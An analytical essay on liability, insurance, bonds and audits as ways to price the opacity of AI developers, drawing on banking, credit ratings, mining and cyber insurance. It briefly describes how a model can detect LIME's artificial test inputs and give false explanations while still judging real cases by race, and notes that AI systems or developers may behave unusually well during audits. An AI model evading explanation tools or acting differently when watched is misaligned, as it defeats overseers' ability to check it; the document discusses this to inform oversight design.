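Raising the developer's stake to $20 billion achieves more than 90% of the possible improvement, so a requirement can work well even if it is smaller than the worst-case loss.

The developer has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover at a fair price would cost it $500 million a year, and 98% of that would pay for harm that victims would otherwise bear themselves.

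The problem is smaller where courts hold firms liable only for carelessness, because a careful firm then pays no damages. If courts expected $105 million of safety spending, a developer with $20 billion would comply, since being careless would cost it at least $120 million a year in safety spending and expected damages. The developer with $1 billion would still choose not to comply. Courts can only enforce a standard of care if they can find out what the developer did, which is difficult when its records are poor.

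Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the firm and the disaster. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares their finances with a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Many start-ups plausibly couldn't, because their assets were mostly algorithms and brands, which lose much of their value in a bankruptcy, and they relied on staff who could leave. These finances date from mid-2025. Anthropic was one of those start-ups, but its share sale since then probably means it could now pay.

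Trout concludes, to his own surprise, that the industry has bigger distortions than judgment-proofness (developers' inability to pay full damages), and he worries more about the race for market share and underinvestment in safety research. That seems right for a $20 billion disaster. But *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no developer could pay for an AI-assisted pandemic on that scale.

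### Which requirement works for an opaque developer?

A minimum asset requirement keeps out firms with too little to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that it also excludes some poor firms whose activities do more good than harm. In his model, the best requirement is therefore always lower than the full harm a firm could cause. The regulator only has to check the firm's assets, so the rule can work even if nobody can check the AI.

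Compulsory insurance lets the poorer firm operate if it can afford the premium, but it works well only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. In the example, an insurer that could see $105 million of safety spending would cut the premium for full cover from $500 million to about $63 million, so the developer would choose to spend the money. If the insurer can't see the spending, the premium stays at $500 million whatever the developer does. Paying that premium leaves the developer with only $500 million to lose, so its incentive to be careful is half as strong as it would be without insurance.

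Requiring insurance can even lead a firm to drop a precaution it would otherwise take. In one of Shavell's examples, restated in millions of dollars, a firm with $50 million could cause $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $2.49 million would reduce the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution saves the firm $2.5 million on average, so the firm takes it. If the law then requires $87 million of assets and insurance combined, the firm pays a premium of about $4 million and has $46 million left to lose. The precaution now saves the firm only $2.3 million on average, so the firm no longer takes it.

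Shavell doesn't discuss AI, but his results suggest that a developer's opacity should affect the type of requirement it faces as well as the amount. Compulsory insurance suits a developer that gives its insurer good access, while one that doesn't should have its own money at stake.

He also argues that financial requirements tend to do harm when the likely victims are the firm's own customers, because customers pay less for riskier products, which already gives the firm a reason to be careful. But a shop that can't compare the open and closed refund agents won't pay less for the riskier one. The argument for a requirement is therefore strongest when an AI system could harm strangers, or when its buyers can't judge its risk.

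In Shavell's model, firms can only change the chance of an accident. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, instead assume that care reduces the size of the harm, and find that excluding judgment-proof parties completely can be the best policy. AI developers can reduce both the chance and the size of harm, for example by testing a model before release and by building a reliable way to shut it down.

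A bond is harder to evade than an asset requirement. Under an asset requirement, a developer could show a regulator $20 billion in January and spend it by June, or put its riskiest model in a subsidiary that owns very little, but it can't spend bond money held in escrow. If the developer instead pays a surety company to guarantee the bond, the surety has to assess the developer's risk much as an insurer would, which is hard when its models are opaque.

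### Depositing the worst case

The closest precedent for a bond scaled to opacity is in environmental economics. Costanza and Perrings (1990), in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management*, proposed that a firm deposit the best current estimate of the largest damage its activity could cause. The deposit would earn interest in escrow, and the firm would get it back only by proving that the damage had not happened or would not happen. Otherwise, the money would pay for repairs and compensation. This moves the burden of proof from the public to the firm, which is usually best placed to reduce the uncertainty.

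Perrings (1989), in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities*, had already suggested how to set the amount. In its simplest form, the rule is

bond = expected loss + conjectured loss.

The expected loss covers the parts of an activity with enough history to estimate probabilities. The conjectured loss covers the parts without precedent, and is roughly the loss from the worst outcome that would not greatly surprise the regulator. The bond includes the conjectured loss without multiplying it by a probability. The regulator revises the bond as evidence arrives.

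Suppose a developer wants to release a new model. Its ordinary mistakes have an expected cost of $50 million and the worst plausible disaster would cost $10 billion, so the developer must post a bond for the sum, $10.05 billion. If the escrow account pays 5% and the developer could earn 8% elsewhere, the bond costs it about $300 million a year. Independent tests then show that the model lacks an ability it would need to cause more than $4 billion of harm. The bond falls to $4.05 billion, which saves the developer $180 million a year. Only $1.5 million of the yearly cost comes from the expected loss, so nearly all of it depends on which disasters the developer can rule out.

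The bond could also delay a release. If the developer expects to make $250 million a year before paying for the bond, it can't afford one above about $8.3 billion. If the required bond were larger, the developer would run the tests first or abandon the model.

Perrings warns that research paid for by the firm would tend to play down the harm. He would use the interest on the bond to pay for public research, so research budgets would grow with the regulator's concern. This would help with AI, but the developer would lose all 8% instead of the three-point difference, which would make the bond much more expensive.

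Even the smaller cost, the difference between the bond's interest and what the money could earn elsewhere, may be too high. In *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty*, Costanza and Cornwell (1992) expected this difference to be minimal on average. In the first example, raising the developer's stake from $1 billion to $20 billion saves society $305 million a year. That justifies tying up another $19 billion only if the difference is below about 1.6 percentage points, and investors in a fast-growing AI company would expect a much larger difference. The calculation leaves out the value to victims of being paid, which could justify a bond by itself.

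The usual alternative is a surety, which Costanza and Cornwell say costs 1% to 5% of the amount it guarantees. They accept that bonds favour large firms, but argue that a firm too small to bear the risk shouldn't pass it on to the public. Small firms could also pool their resources or choose safer activities. A small AI developer could make its work safer by limiting what its system can do.

The hardest part is deciding when to return the money. Costanza and Cornwell propose having a quasi-judicial body decide this, relying on independent science. Firms that build new wetlands to replace ones they destroy usually provide financial assurance for only five to ten years, which is too short to tell whether the new wetlands will work (UC Davis Law, 2023). An AI developer might update its model every month, and each update could bring back doubts that earlier tests had settled. If the developer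 publishes the model's parameters, it can never withdraw them, so a regulator might never be confident enough to return the bond.

Despite these problems, the approach seems more promising for new technologies than for familiar ones. Kysar makes a similar case for nanotechnology, where both the risks and the benefits are very uncertain.

### What happened with mines

US regulators have long required mining companies to post bonds to cover the cost of restoring the land. Boyd reviewed US rules on environmental bonds and other financial assurance, and found that the rules significantly improved cost recovery, deterrence and enforcement, although their design could be better.

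The most common problem is that the bonds are too small. UC Davis Law says financial assurance for mines and hazardous waste sites often falls short of actual costs. Costanza and Cornwell describe mine bonds so small that companies found it cheaper to default than to restore the site. The owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, leaving a bond of less than $10 million for a clean-up that cost more than $150 million.

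Several states also let financially strong coal companies "self-bond", which means promising to pay without setting money aside. In 2015 and 2016, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, which together held more than $2 billion of self-bonds, went bankrupt. For a while regulators were relying on promises from bankrupt firms, though the companies later replaced much of the self-bonding with better guarantees.

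An AI developer that proves it can pay might still be unable to pay after a disaster, because much of its wealth is the value of its shares, which the disaster would destroy. A regulator should count only assets that would survive a disaster.

Restoring a mine is also a near-certain expense that engineers can estimate fairly well. If regulators still set mining bonds too low, an AI regulator would probably struggle to defend a $10 billion bond based on a disaster that has never happened.

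### The nuclear precedent and the AI proposals

The most common precedent in AI proposals is nuclear power. In the United States, insurers would pay the first $500 million after an accident, reactor operators would together pay up to about $16 billion more, and Congress would decide how to cover anything beyond that.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for AI disasters. The developer alone would be liable, even if it hadn't been careless. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to buy insurance. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, so developers would have one less reason to keep their safety records secret. Victims would still have to prove that the developer's AI caused the harm. Trout expects insurers to inspect developers, as nuclear insurers' engineers inspect power plants. Opacity could therefore affect the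 premium, but he gives no formula for it.

The nuclear industry also inspects itself, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by showing the company's board and the federal regulator warnings that the two executives had ignored. A similar institute for AI, with as much access and influence, might reduce opacity more than any surcharge.

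*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance for developers of the most advanced models, an industry pool for recurring smaller losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme ones. The abstract describes turning safety practices into insurable standards but doesn't mention opacity. Opacity could affect premiums if those standards included access for auditors. However, most of the uncertainty about an opaque model concerns extreme losses. If the government covered those at a flat price, insurers would have less reason to charge developers for that uncertainty.

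Friedman proposes that when a developer can't pay for a catastrophe, other developers cover the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could approximate from inputs such as its computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. Friedman doesn't list opacity among these inputs. If the developer in the first example paid its $1 billion and left $49 billion unpaid, a competitor with a 20% share would owe $9.8 billion whether or not it had let auditors in. Friedman warns that a rule based on parameter counts can miss dangerous smaller models, and this formula would have the same weakness.

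The formula matters less if developers watch each other. A firm that might owe $9.8 billion for a competitor's mistake has a strong reason to demand audits of that competitor, and Friedman suggests an antitrust exemption so that developers could agree on them. But the scheme starts only once a court has found someone liable, so nobody pays if poor records prevent that finding.

For disasters too large for any insurer, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on the amount of computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Nuclear operators paid a similar fee, but it depended only on a plant's maximum power, so it gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would also base the AI fee on estimated risk, by surveying experts and the developers themselves with the Bayesian Truth Serum.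 This method asks people for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, and rewards answers that turn out more common than predicted. Under certain conditions, honesty is then the best strategy if most others are honest.

The survey lets developers report how risky they think their models are without revealing how the models work. But opacity affects the fee only indirectly, if at all. The sample question is how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing is to cause a disaster, so an open developer and a closed one could pay the same. The fee also depends on the estimate, not on how uncertain the experts are. The agency could fix this by adding a margin when experts disagree and reducing it for developers whose evidence settles the disagreement.

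Trout (2025) prefers a compulsory scheme limited to catastrophic risks, ideally run by a mutual insurer that the main developers own together. The scheme would bar a developer from insuring only itself. The mutual could charge closed members more so that open members don't subsidise them, but the closed members could vote against this.

### When courts presume a defect

Liability law can charge for opacity without a formula, by making developers who withhold evidence more likely to lose in court. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

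A second presumption can apply even when the manufacturer has disclosed everything. The court must presume a defect, or its connection to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The first rule charges developers for withholding access, and the second charges them for uninterpretable workings. Only the first charge is easy for a developer to avoid. Suppose a victim claims $100 million and has a 60% chance of winning with the developer's logs, or 30% without them. Under ordinary rules, hiding the logs saves the developer $30 million on average. If hiding them triggers a presumption that raises the victim's chance to 80%, it costs the developer $20 million on average instead.

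The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the manufacturer has, so a developer that never kept logs may escape the first presumption. The directive also covers only harm to individuals, mainly injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The shop couldn't use it to recover mistaken refunds, and customers whose data leaked would usually have no claim under it unless the leak caused a recognised psychological injury.

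A presumption also has little effect on a developer that can't pay. If the harm is $50 billion and the developer has $1 billion, raising the victims' chance of winning from 30% to 80% increases the developer's expected payment after a disaster from $300 million to only $800 million. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller harms that suggest a risk of catastrophe, so that the developer pays while it still has money. Trout objects that courts and juries would have to guess how closely the smaller harm was related to the catastrophic risk, and that developers might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on safety.

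### What the law already requires

No US federal or state law appears to require developers of advanced AI models to carry insurance, post a bond or prove that they can pay. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act address the risk that these models could cause catastrophes mainly by requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of its 2022 proposal for a liability law, which it has since withdrawn.

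Self-driving cars are an exception. California requires companies that test them on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or proof of self-insurance. The amount doesn't depend on how well anyone understands the car's software. A fixed amount is tolerable for cars because a crash causes limited harm and leaves physical evidence, but neither is true of a general-purpose AI model.

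A rule for developers could keep California's choice of instruments and make the amount depend on evidence. A regulator might require $20 billion while a model's worst plausible harm is unknown, then reduce that to $5 billion once independent tests or enforced limits rule out the larger disasters. Insurance should count towards the total only if the insurer can see the developer's precautions, because otherwise the requirement could weaken the developer's reasons to take them.

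## Would firms become more transparent or only produce more documents?

If a developer can lower a financial requirement by supplying evidence, it has a reason to supply the cheapest evidence that counts. Suppose an insurer adds $500,000 a year to the premium for the closed refund agent and will drop the surcharge if the developer shows that the agent behaves well. A consultant's report based on interviews and the developer's own documents costs $60,000. An audit in which outsiders read the logs and test the agent costs $400,000. If either removes the whole surcharge, the report saves the developer $440,000 and the audit saves only $100,000. The developer would buy the report, and the insurer would give up $500,000 and learn almost nothing about how the agent behaves.

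A smaller discount for the report may not lead the developer to choose the audit. The audit would save the developer $100,000, and the report would save more than that with any discount above $160,000. The developer saves more with the audit only if the audit's discount exceeds the report's by more than $340,000, the difference in their costs.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) studies a general version of this problem, in which a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. Its example is paying teachers according to test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favor of the basic skills on the test. In the model, a worker has limited attention, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward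 should be, and the best contract can even be a fixed wage.

In the simplest case, with one measured task, one unmeasured task and no aversion to risk, the best reward for each extra unit of measured work is

reward = value of measured work − (value of unmeasured work × amount of it displaced).

Suppose the insurer values an extra week of the developer's staff time at $5,000 when spent on documents and $20,000 when spent helping outside testers. If each week on documents reduces help for testers by 0.3 weeks, the formula gives $5,000 − 0.3 × $20,000, or −$1,000, so the insurer should pay nothing for documents. If the reduction is only 0.1 weeks, the reward should be $3,000 per week. The formula assumes that the developer would give testers some help without a reward, which may not be true of a developer that has refused them all access.

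An insurer can partly measure testers' access, so charging for opacity need not be as bad as paying teachers by test scores. But the insurer can count documents much more easily than it can judge whether testers saw anything important.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulation provides large-scale evidence on this problem. From 2007, German banks could calculate the capital they needed for loans from their own estimates of how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant less capital. The supervisor first had to certify each model used for these estimates, and many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so the process produced many documents.

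*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses loan records from Germany's central bank to find out what happened to banks' estimates of the chance that a firm would default within a year. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so two banks could lend to the same firm in the same year when only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

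Banks' default estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they didn't, which reduced required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with the lower estimates, which suggests they knew the borrowers were no safer. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for all loans under the new approach by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

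Banks don't seem to have done this by simply lowering old estimates, since an existing loan's estimate did not change significantly when the loan moved to the new approach. But in 2010, the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated actual defaults by about one percentage point more than those for loans made in the year before it. The models became less accurate once they affected capital, which could have happened without anyone falsifying a number. AI test scores can mislead in the same way when developers train models on the test material.

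The same thing seems to have happened in the United States. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014), an early draft, compared 15 very large banks' risk estimates for 14,870 loan facilities that several banks shared. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from low estimates, reported lower risk for the same borrower. The difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third. The link with capital was concentrated in loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion and outsiders have less information to check the estimates.

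Regulators can check trading models more quickly by counting exceptions, the days on which losses exceed the level the bank reported. In *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian banks between 2002 and 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, below the 0.63 expected from an accurate model. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter.

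The good average also hid a large rise in exceptions, from 0.09 a quarter in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009. Banks' clean records before the financial crisis were therefore poor evidence of what would happen during it.

Begley and colleagues tested whether struggling banks just had worse models by comparing banks on either side of the point where a fifth exception in a year brings closer supervision and a higher capital multiplier. Banks just past that point had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply there. A better explanation is that banks past the point had already incurred much of the penalty and had less to lose from further exceptions. A charge with one big step could have the same effect on a developer that had already lost its discount.

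Banks can also legally reduce their reported risk through the methods they choose. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, found that banks with little equity make less conservative choices, for example about how much past data to use.

These results weaken the case for a charge on AI that relies on developers' own estimates. Bank loans default often enough for researchers to discover the bias within a few years, but researchers could not check a developer's estimate for a very rare disaster in the same way.

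### Ratings that the seller paid for

An outside assessor should be more reliable than the firm itself, but this depends heavily on who pays the assessor. Before 2008, credit ratings affected how much capital banks had to hold against securities, and some pension funds could buy only those with good ratings. The firms that sold the securities paid the rating agencies. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) summarised a US Senate investigation of the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The agencies later downgraded to junk 93% of the subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 that had received the top rating, AAA, and 91% of those issued in 2007.

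The damage went well beyond the subprime securities from those two years. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) counts 36,346 cases in 2007 and 2008 in which Moody's downgraded a slice of a complex security. Nearly a third of these slices had been rated AAA.

Downgrades alone don't show that the fees corrupted the ratings. House prices fell, and the agencies had little data on newer kinds of mortgage, so honest analysts could have made some of the same mistakes. The emails that Levin quotes are stronger evidence. In early 2007, a UBS banker failed to cooperate with analysts rating a bundle of securities called Vertical. One S&P analyst wrote that the deals were "likely not to perform". Both agencies still rated Vertical's top four slices AAA, in effect letting the seller withhold information without penalty. They downgraded the bundle six months later.

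The agencies also avoided re-evaluating their existing ratings. In July 2006, S&P adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities but didn't apply it to those it had already rated. Doing so would probably have meant downgrading many of them. Moody's made the same choice when it strengthened its own model.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) is a cleaner test of the effect of fees. Moody's began charging the issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, while S&P charged investors until 1974. When only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P to the same bonds. After S&P switched, its ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average and the difference disappeared. Ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The increase lowered the bonds' interest rate by about a tenth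 of a percentage point, saving the average issuer $51,000 a year.

However, higher ratings can also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same changes at Moody's and S&P, and finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults. This may be because paying issuers share more information with the agency. Both findings can be true, because an agency could learn more about every issuer while being slightly too generous to the most valuable ones.

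Auditing AI developers would probably be more like rating mortgage securities than like rating corporate bonds in the 1970s. An agency that rates many ordinary companies can lose one without much harm, but a few investment banks brought the agencies enormous amounts of mortgage business. The three largest agencies' revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, mostly from rating complex products. A few AI developers could likewise provide most of an auditor's income, and an auditor that gave one of them a failing result might lose a customer it couldn't replace.

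A trusted document can also discourage people from doing their own checks. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, concluded that major firms and investors had blindly relied on the credit rating agencies. If an AI certificate had the same effect, customers would stop asking for logs and tests, and developers would become less transparent than they were before anyone charged for opacity.

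### Yes on a form, no on the server

Cyber insurers have long based their prices partly on questionnaires. Trout and colleagues say that policyholders often answer them incorrectly, sometimes because they misunderstand the question and sometimes deliberately. A questionnaire also describes a company on only one day of the year.

In 2022, a company lost its insurance policy in a dispute over one answer it had given the insurer. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, had told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. After a ransomware attack on the company in May, Travelers investigated and alleged that multi-factor authentication protected only the company's firewall, not the server the attackers had used. Travelers sued in July to cancel the policy. In August the company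 agreed to treat the policy as though it had never existed, so no court decided whether the company had lied or misread the question.

The external scans that cyber insurers now use take minutes and don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they show only what an attacker would see from the internet. A scan could find an exposed login page but miss an unprotected server inside the network. Records from the company that hosts a customer's systems can show more, such as which accounts require a second proof of identity. Cyber insurers have made agreements with the large cloud companies to get this information.

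The same approach could work for shops that deploy AI agents. Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers could tell insurers which version of a model a customer uses, whether the content filter is on and how often the agent takes high-impact actions. A shop would find it much harder to fake these records than an answer on a form. The records would be less reliable in a dispute over whether the model itself was at fault, because the provider would have a reason to distort them.

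### Cheap transparency for AI

An AI developer that doesn't want to open its system could instead explain individual decisions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a suggestion from the international body of insurance supervisors that insurers could use complex AI on condition that they also use explanation tools and that everyone recognises the tools' limitations. One such tool, LIME, explains a single decision by creating many slightly altered copies of the case, recording what the model decides for each, and fitting a simple formula that shows which facts seemed to matter.

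A dishonest developer can exploit the way LIME creates those copies. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend by looking only at race. They added a second model that detected the artificial copies, which tend to look unlike real people, and answered them using an irrelevant fact. LIME then reported the irrelevant fact as the main reason, although the system still judged every real defendant by race. An auditor who only ran LIME would confirm the false explanation, but testing the system on realistic cases that differed only in race would probably expose it.

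A developer could also publish more about how it builds and monitors its models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how their models are built and used. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, and companies were most secretive about training data, training compute and what happens after release.

The fall in transparency scores is probably smaller than it looks. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the 2025 edition was the first to change the original indicators, and it also added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The earlier rise, from an average of 37 in 2023, was measured on the original indicators. Still, some companies' scores fell sharply, including Meta's, which dropped from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritise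 transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives.

Business customers may give AI companies some incentive to be transparent by demanding to know how models are built. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that companies selling mainly to other businesses are considerably more transparent. On the indicators about how they build their models, the four such companies averaged about five times as many points as the other nine. With only four companies in that group, the gap could have other causes.

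An insurer that tied its discount to the index would face the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe, because companies can earn points for disclosures that have little to do with danger. Fortune (2023) reported that Hugging Face's BLOOMZ model came second in the first edition with 53 points, despite scoring zero in the categories for risks and measures to reduce them. A disclosure can also be false. The index is useful for comparing how much companies publish, but if an insurer offered $10,000 a point, companies would mostly earn the points that cost them least.

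Legal protection can reward firms for producing documents much more than any discount would. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, proposed to shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for catastrophic harms if they had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. If a developer with $20 billion in assets faced a 0.5% chance each year of losing all of it to such liability, the protection would be worth up to $100 million a year, and the reports needed to get it might cost perhaps $1 million. The exception for recklessness might discourage the worst reports, but victims would have to prove recklessness, which is difficult when the developer controls the records.

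### When a price did change behaviour

Charging firms for risk can lead them to reduce it, not only to produce more documents. Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce accidents comes from the underground fuel tanks whose owners had been reluctant to test them. When Michigan ended its state clean-up fund in the 1990s, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which based their prices on features such as a tank's age and construction. In a 2011 paper, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%. They estimated that it prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years, with benefits of more than $400 million.

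The price worked because owners could often lower it most cheaply by replacing a bad tank. An owner can't easily make a 30-year-old steel tank look new on paper, and a new tank leaks less. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a new tank is probably an enforced limit on what it can do, such as payment software that blocks large refunds.

Car insurance offers evidence on behaviour that changes from day to day. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large US insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let a device record their driving for a short time. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, which alone would help the insurer set prices but would not prevent crashes. But those who accepted also became about 30% safer while the device was recording. An insurer that wants safer driving all year may therefore need to monitor all year, and an AI developer has the same incentive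 to behave unusually well during a three-week audit.

The evidence from fire and building insurance is suggestive but not conclusive. Trout and colleagues describe a schedule that uses more than 1,200 data points to score how well American communities adopt and enforce building codes. Scoring enforcement is a sensible defence against codes that exist only on paper. They also cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date codes brings $11 of benefits for every $1 of cost. That shows the codes are worth having, but it doesn't show that cheaper insurance persuaded any town to adopt them.

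The figures for cyber insurance are more encouraging, although they have similar weaknesses. In a survey of German businesses cited by Trout and colleagues, cyber losses at insured firms rose by about 70% over four years, compared with about 250% across the economy. Insurers may have helped their customers improve security. Firms with better security may also have been more likely to buy insurance, or insurers may have turned away firms with weaker security.

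As ransomware spread, the difference in average loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) between the best and worst quarters of cyber insurers also grew, from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that scrutiny works, but careful selection of customers could explain much of the gap without anyone becoming more secure. Most academics they cite are sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm. Insurance can even encourage ransomware, because criminals expect insured victims to pay.

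In the more convincing cases, the insurer charged for something close to the cause of the loss, such as an old tank or hard braking. Much of the evidence an AI developer can offer is further from the cause. Neither a safety policy nor a description of its training data stops an agent from leaking data.

### Making evidence harder to fake

Regulators and insurers have several ways to make a document more expensive to fake than to earn.

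| Remedy | What it costs | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A third party chooses the auditor | A shared fund and staff to run it, and auditors who may know the system less well | Anything the developer hides from every auditor |
| Auditors get direct access | Perhaps $1 million or more, plus the risk of leaks | Careful deception, and changes after the audit |
| A second auditor rechecks a random sample | A second fee for each system in the sample | Faults that both auditors overlook |
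| The insurer cancels cover for false statements | Little for the insurer, but victims may go unpaid | Statements that are true but uninformative |
| The charge rises after an incident | Reliable incident records | A rare danger, until it happens |
| Discounts apply only to claims that an outsider has reproduced | Repeated tests | Problems about which the developer made no claim |

The best evidence for changing who chooses the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected a group of factories and assigned each an auditor at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. They were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system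 to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories also polluted less, so more accurate reports led them to change their behaviour. The auditors later received bonuses for accuracy as well. Because the experiment tested these changes as a package, it can't show which mattered most.

Independent supervisors can know less about the firms they oversee. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied a central European supervisor's takeover of some banks from national authorities. The central supervisor made banks hold more capital than locally supervised banks for loans to the same firm, and it ended the favourable treatment of large banks. But the banks' risk models also lost some information. A randomly assigned AI auditor might similarly be harder to influence but slower to understand the system. That slower understanding would matter more for investigating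 whether a new model was hiding something than for counting an agent's failures on standard tasks.

Insurers can deter superficial audits at low cost by rechecking a few at random, if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a developer saves $340,000 a year by getting a friendly auditor to pass off a superficial review as a thorough one. If the insurer rechecks 10% of audits at $400,000 each, the average cost is $40,000 per developer. If a recheck always exposes a superficial review, a penalty above $3.4 million is enough to deter it. If a recheck exposes it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $6.8 million, which a small start-up might not be able to pay.

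Cancelling the policy, as happened to International Control Services, is an even larger penalty, but it has worse side effects. When a policy covers harm to other people, cancellation can leave victims with a claim against a firm that has no money. The option to cancel also gives the insurer less reason to check a firm's answers before selling the policy, since it can collect premiums from everyone and investigate only those who claim. A fairer rule for liability insurance would make the insurer pay the victims and then recover the money from the policyholder.

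Raising the charge after an incident is the weakest remedy for rare disasters. If misleading documents save a developer $500,000 a year, and there is a 2% chance each year that an incident exposes them, the later charge must exceed $25 million to deter the developer. Begley and colleagues note that a bank short of capital may choose to save money now and risk a higher charge later, when raising capital may be easier. A start-up close to running out of cash has the same motive.

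Whatever the remedy, the evidence needs an expiry date. S&P eventually adopted a policy of retesting old ratings within a year of changing its model. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues suggest repeating technical tests about every quarter and the full audit every year. They also suggest giving customers time, before the premium changes, to fix the faults that auditors find. This gives customers less reason to fear an honest audit, although a developer might leave faults alone until an auditor found them.

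Paying only for claims that an outsider has reproduced is the most direct way to deal with the problem of the consultant's report. Suppose the refund agent's developer claims that the agent makes a serious mistake less than once in 10,000 tasks. The insurer chooses 30,000 realistic tasks, keeps them secret and has an outsider run them. If the agent makes no serious mistakes, the result supports the claim at the usual 95% standard. The outsider only has to reproduce the failure rate, because the agent's individual answers will vary from run to run. At an assumed $1 a task, the test costs $30,000, half the price of the report, and is far more informative.

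The cost rises quickly for rarer failures. Supporting a claim of fewer than one serious mistake in a million tasks would take three million tasks and cost $3 million, six times the surcharge. Unless many customers shared that cost, the developer would pay the surcharge or look for an insurer that still accepted the report.

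## Is a charge on opacity better than a rule against it?

A regulator could require independent tests instead of charging developers that skip them. For the closed refund agent, the regulator could charge the developer $500,000 a year until outsiders can check the agent, require the developer to give auditors access, or ban shops from using the agent until someone has verified how it behaves.

The options differ most when checking is hard. Under the charge, the developer can pay and stay closed. Under the duty, it has to give auditors access, but it can go on selling the agent even if they learn little. Under the ban, it can sell the agent only if the auditors have access and can reach a conclusion. Nobody can fully interpret a large language model, so a strict ban would cover almost every current agent, including many that do more good than harm. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggested waivers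 for banks because of the same worry. A workable ban would have to apply to particular uses, such as moving large sums without approval.

### When nobody knows what openness costs

Economists have studied the choice between charges and rules mostly for pollution. A charge fixes the price of polluting and lets firms decide how much to pollute, while a limit fixes the amount but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

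Suppose ten banks use closed AI systems for payments. Opening its system to auditors would cost the first bank $1 million a year, the second $2 million, and so on up to $10 million. If audits are harder than expected, every figure doubles. The regulator has to choose a policy before it knows which set of costs is right. It can charge each bank that keeps its system closed $8.5 million a year, or it can allow only two closed systems and let the banks bid for the two places.

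| | If audits are cheap | If audits are expensive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banks still closed under the charge | 2 | 6 |
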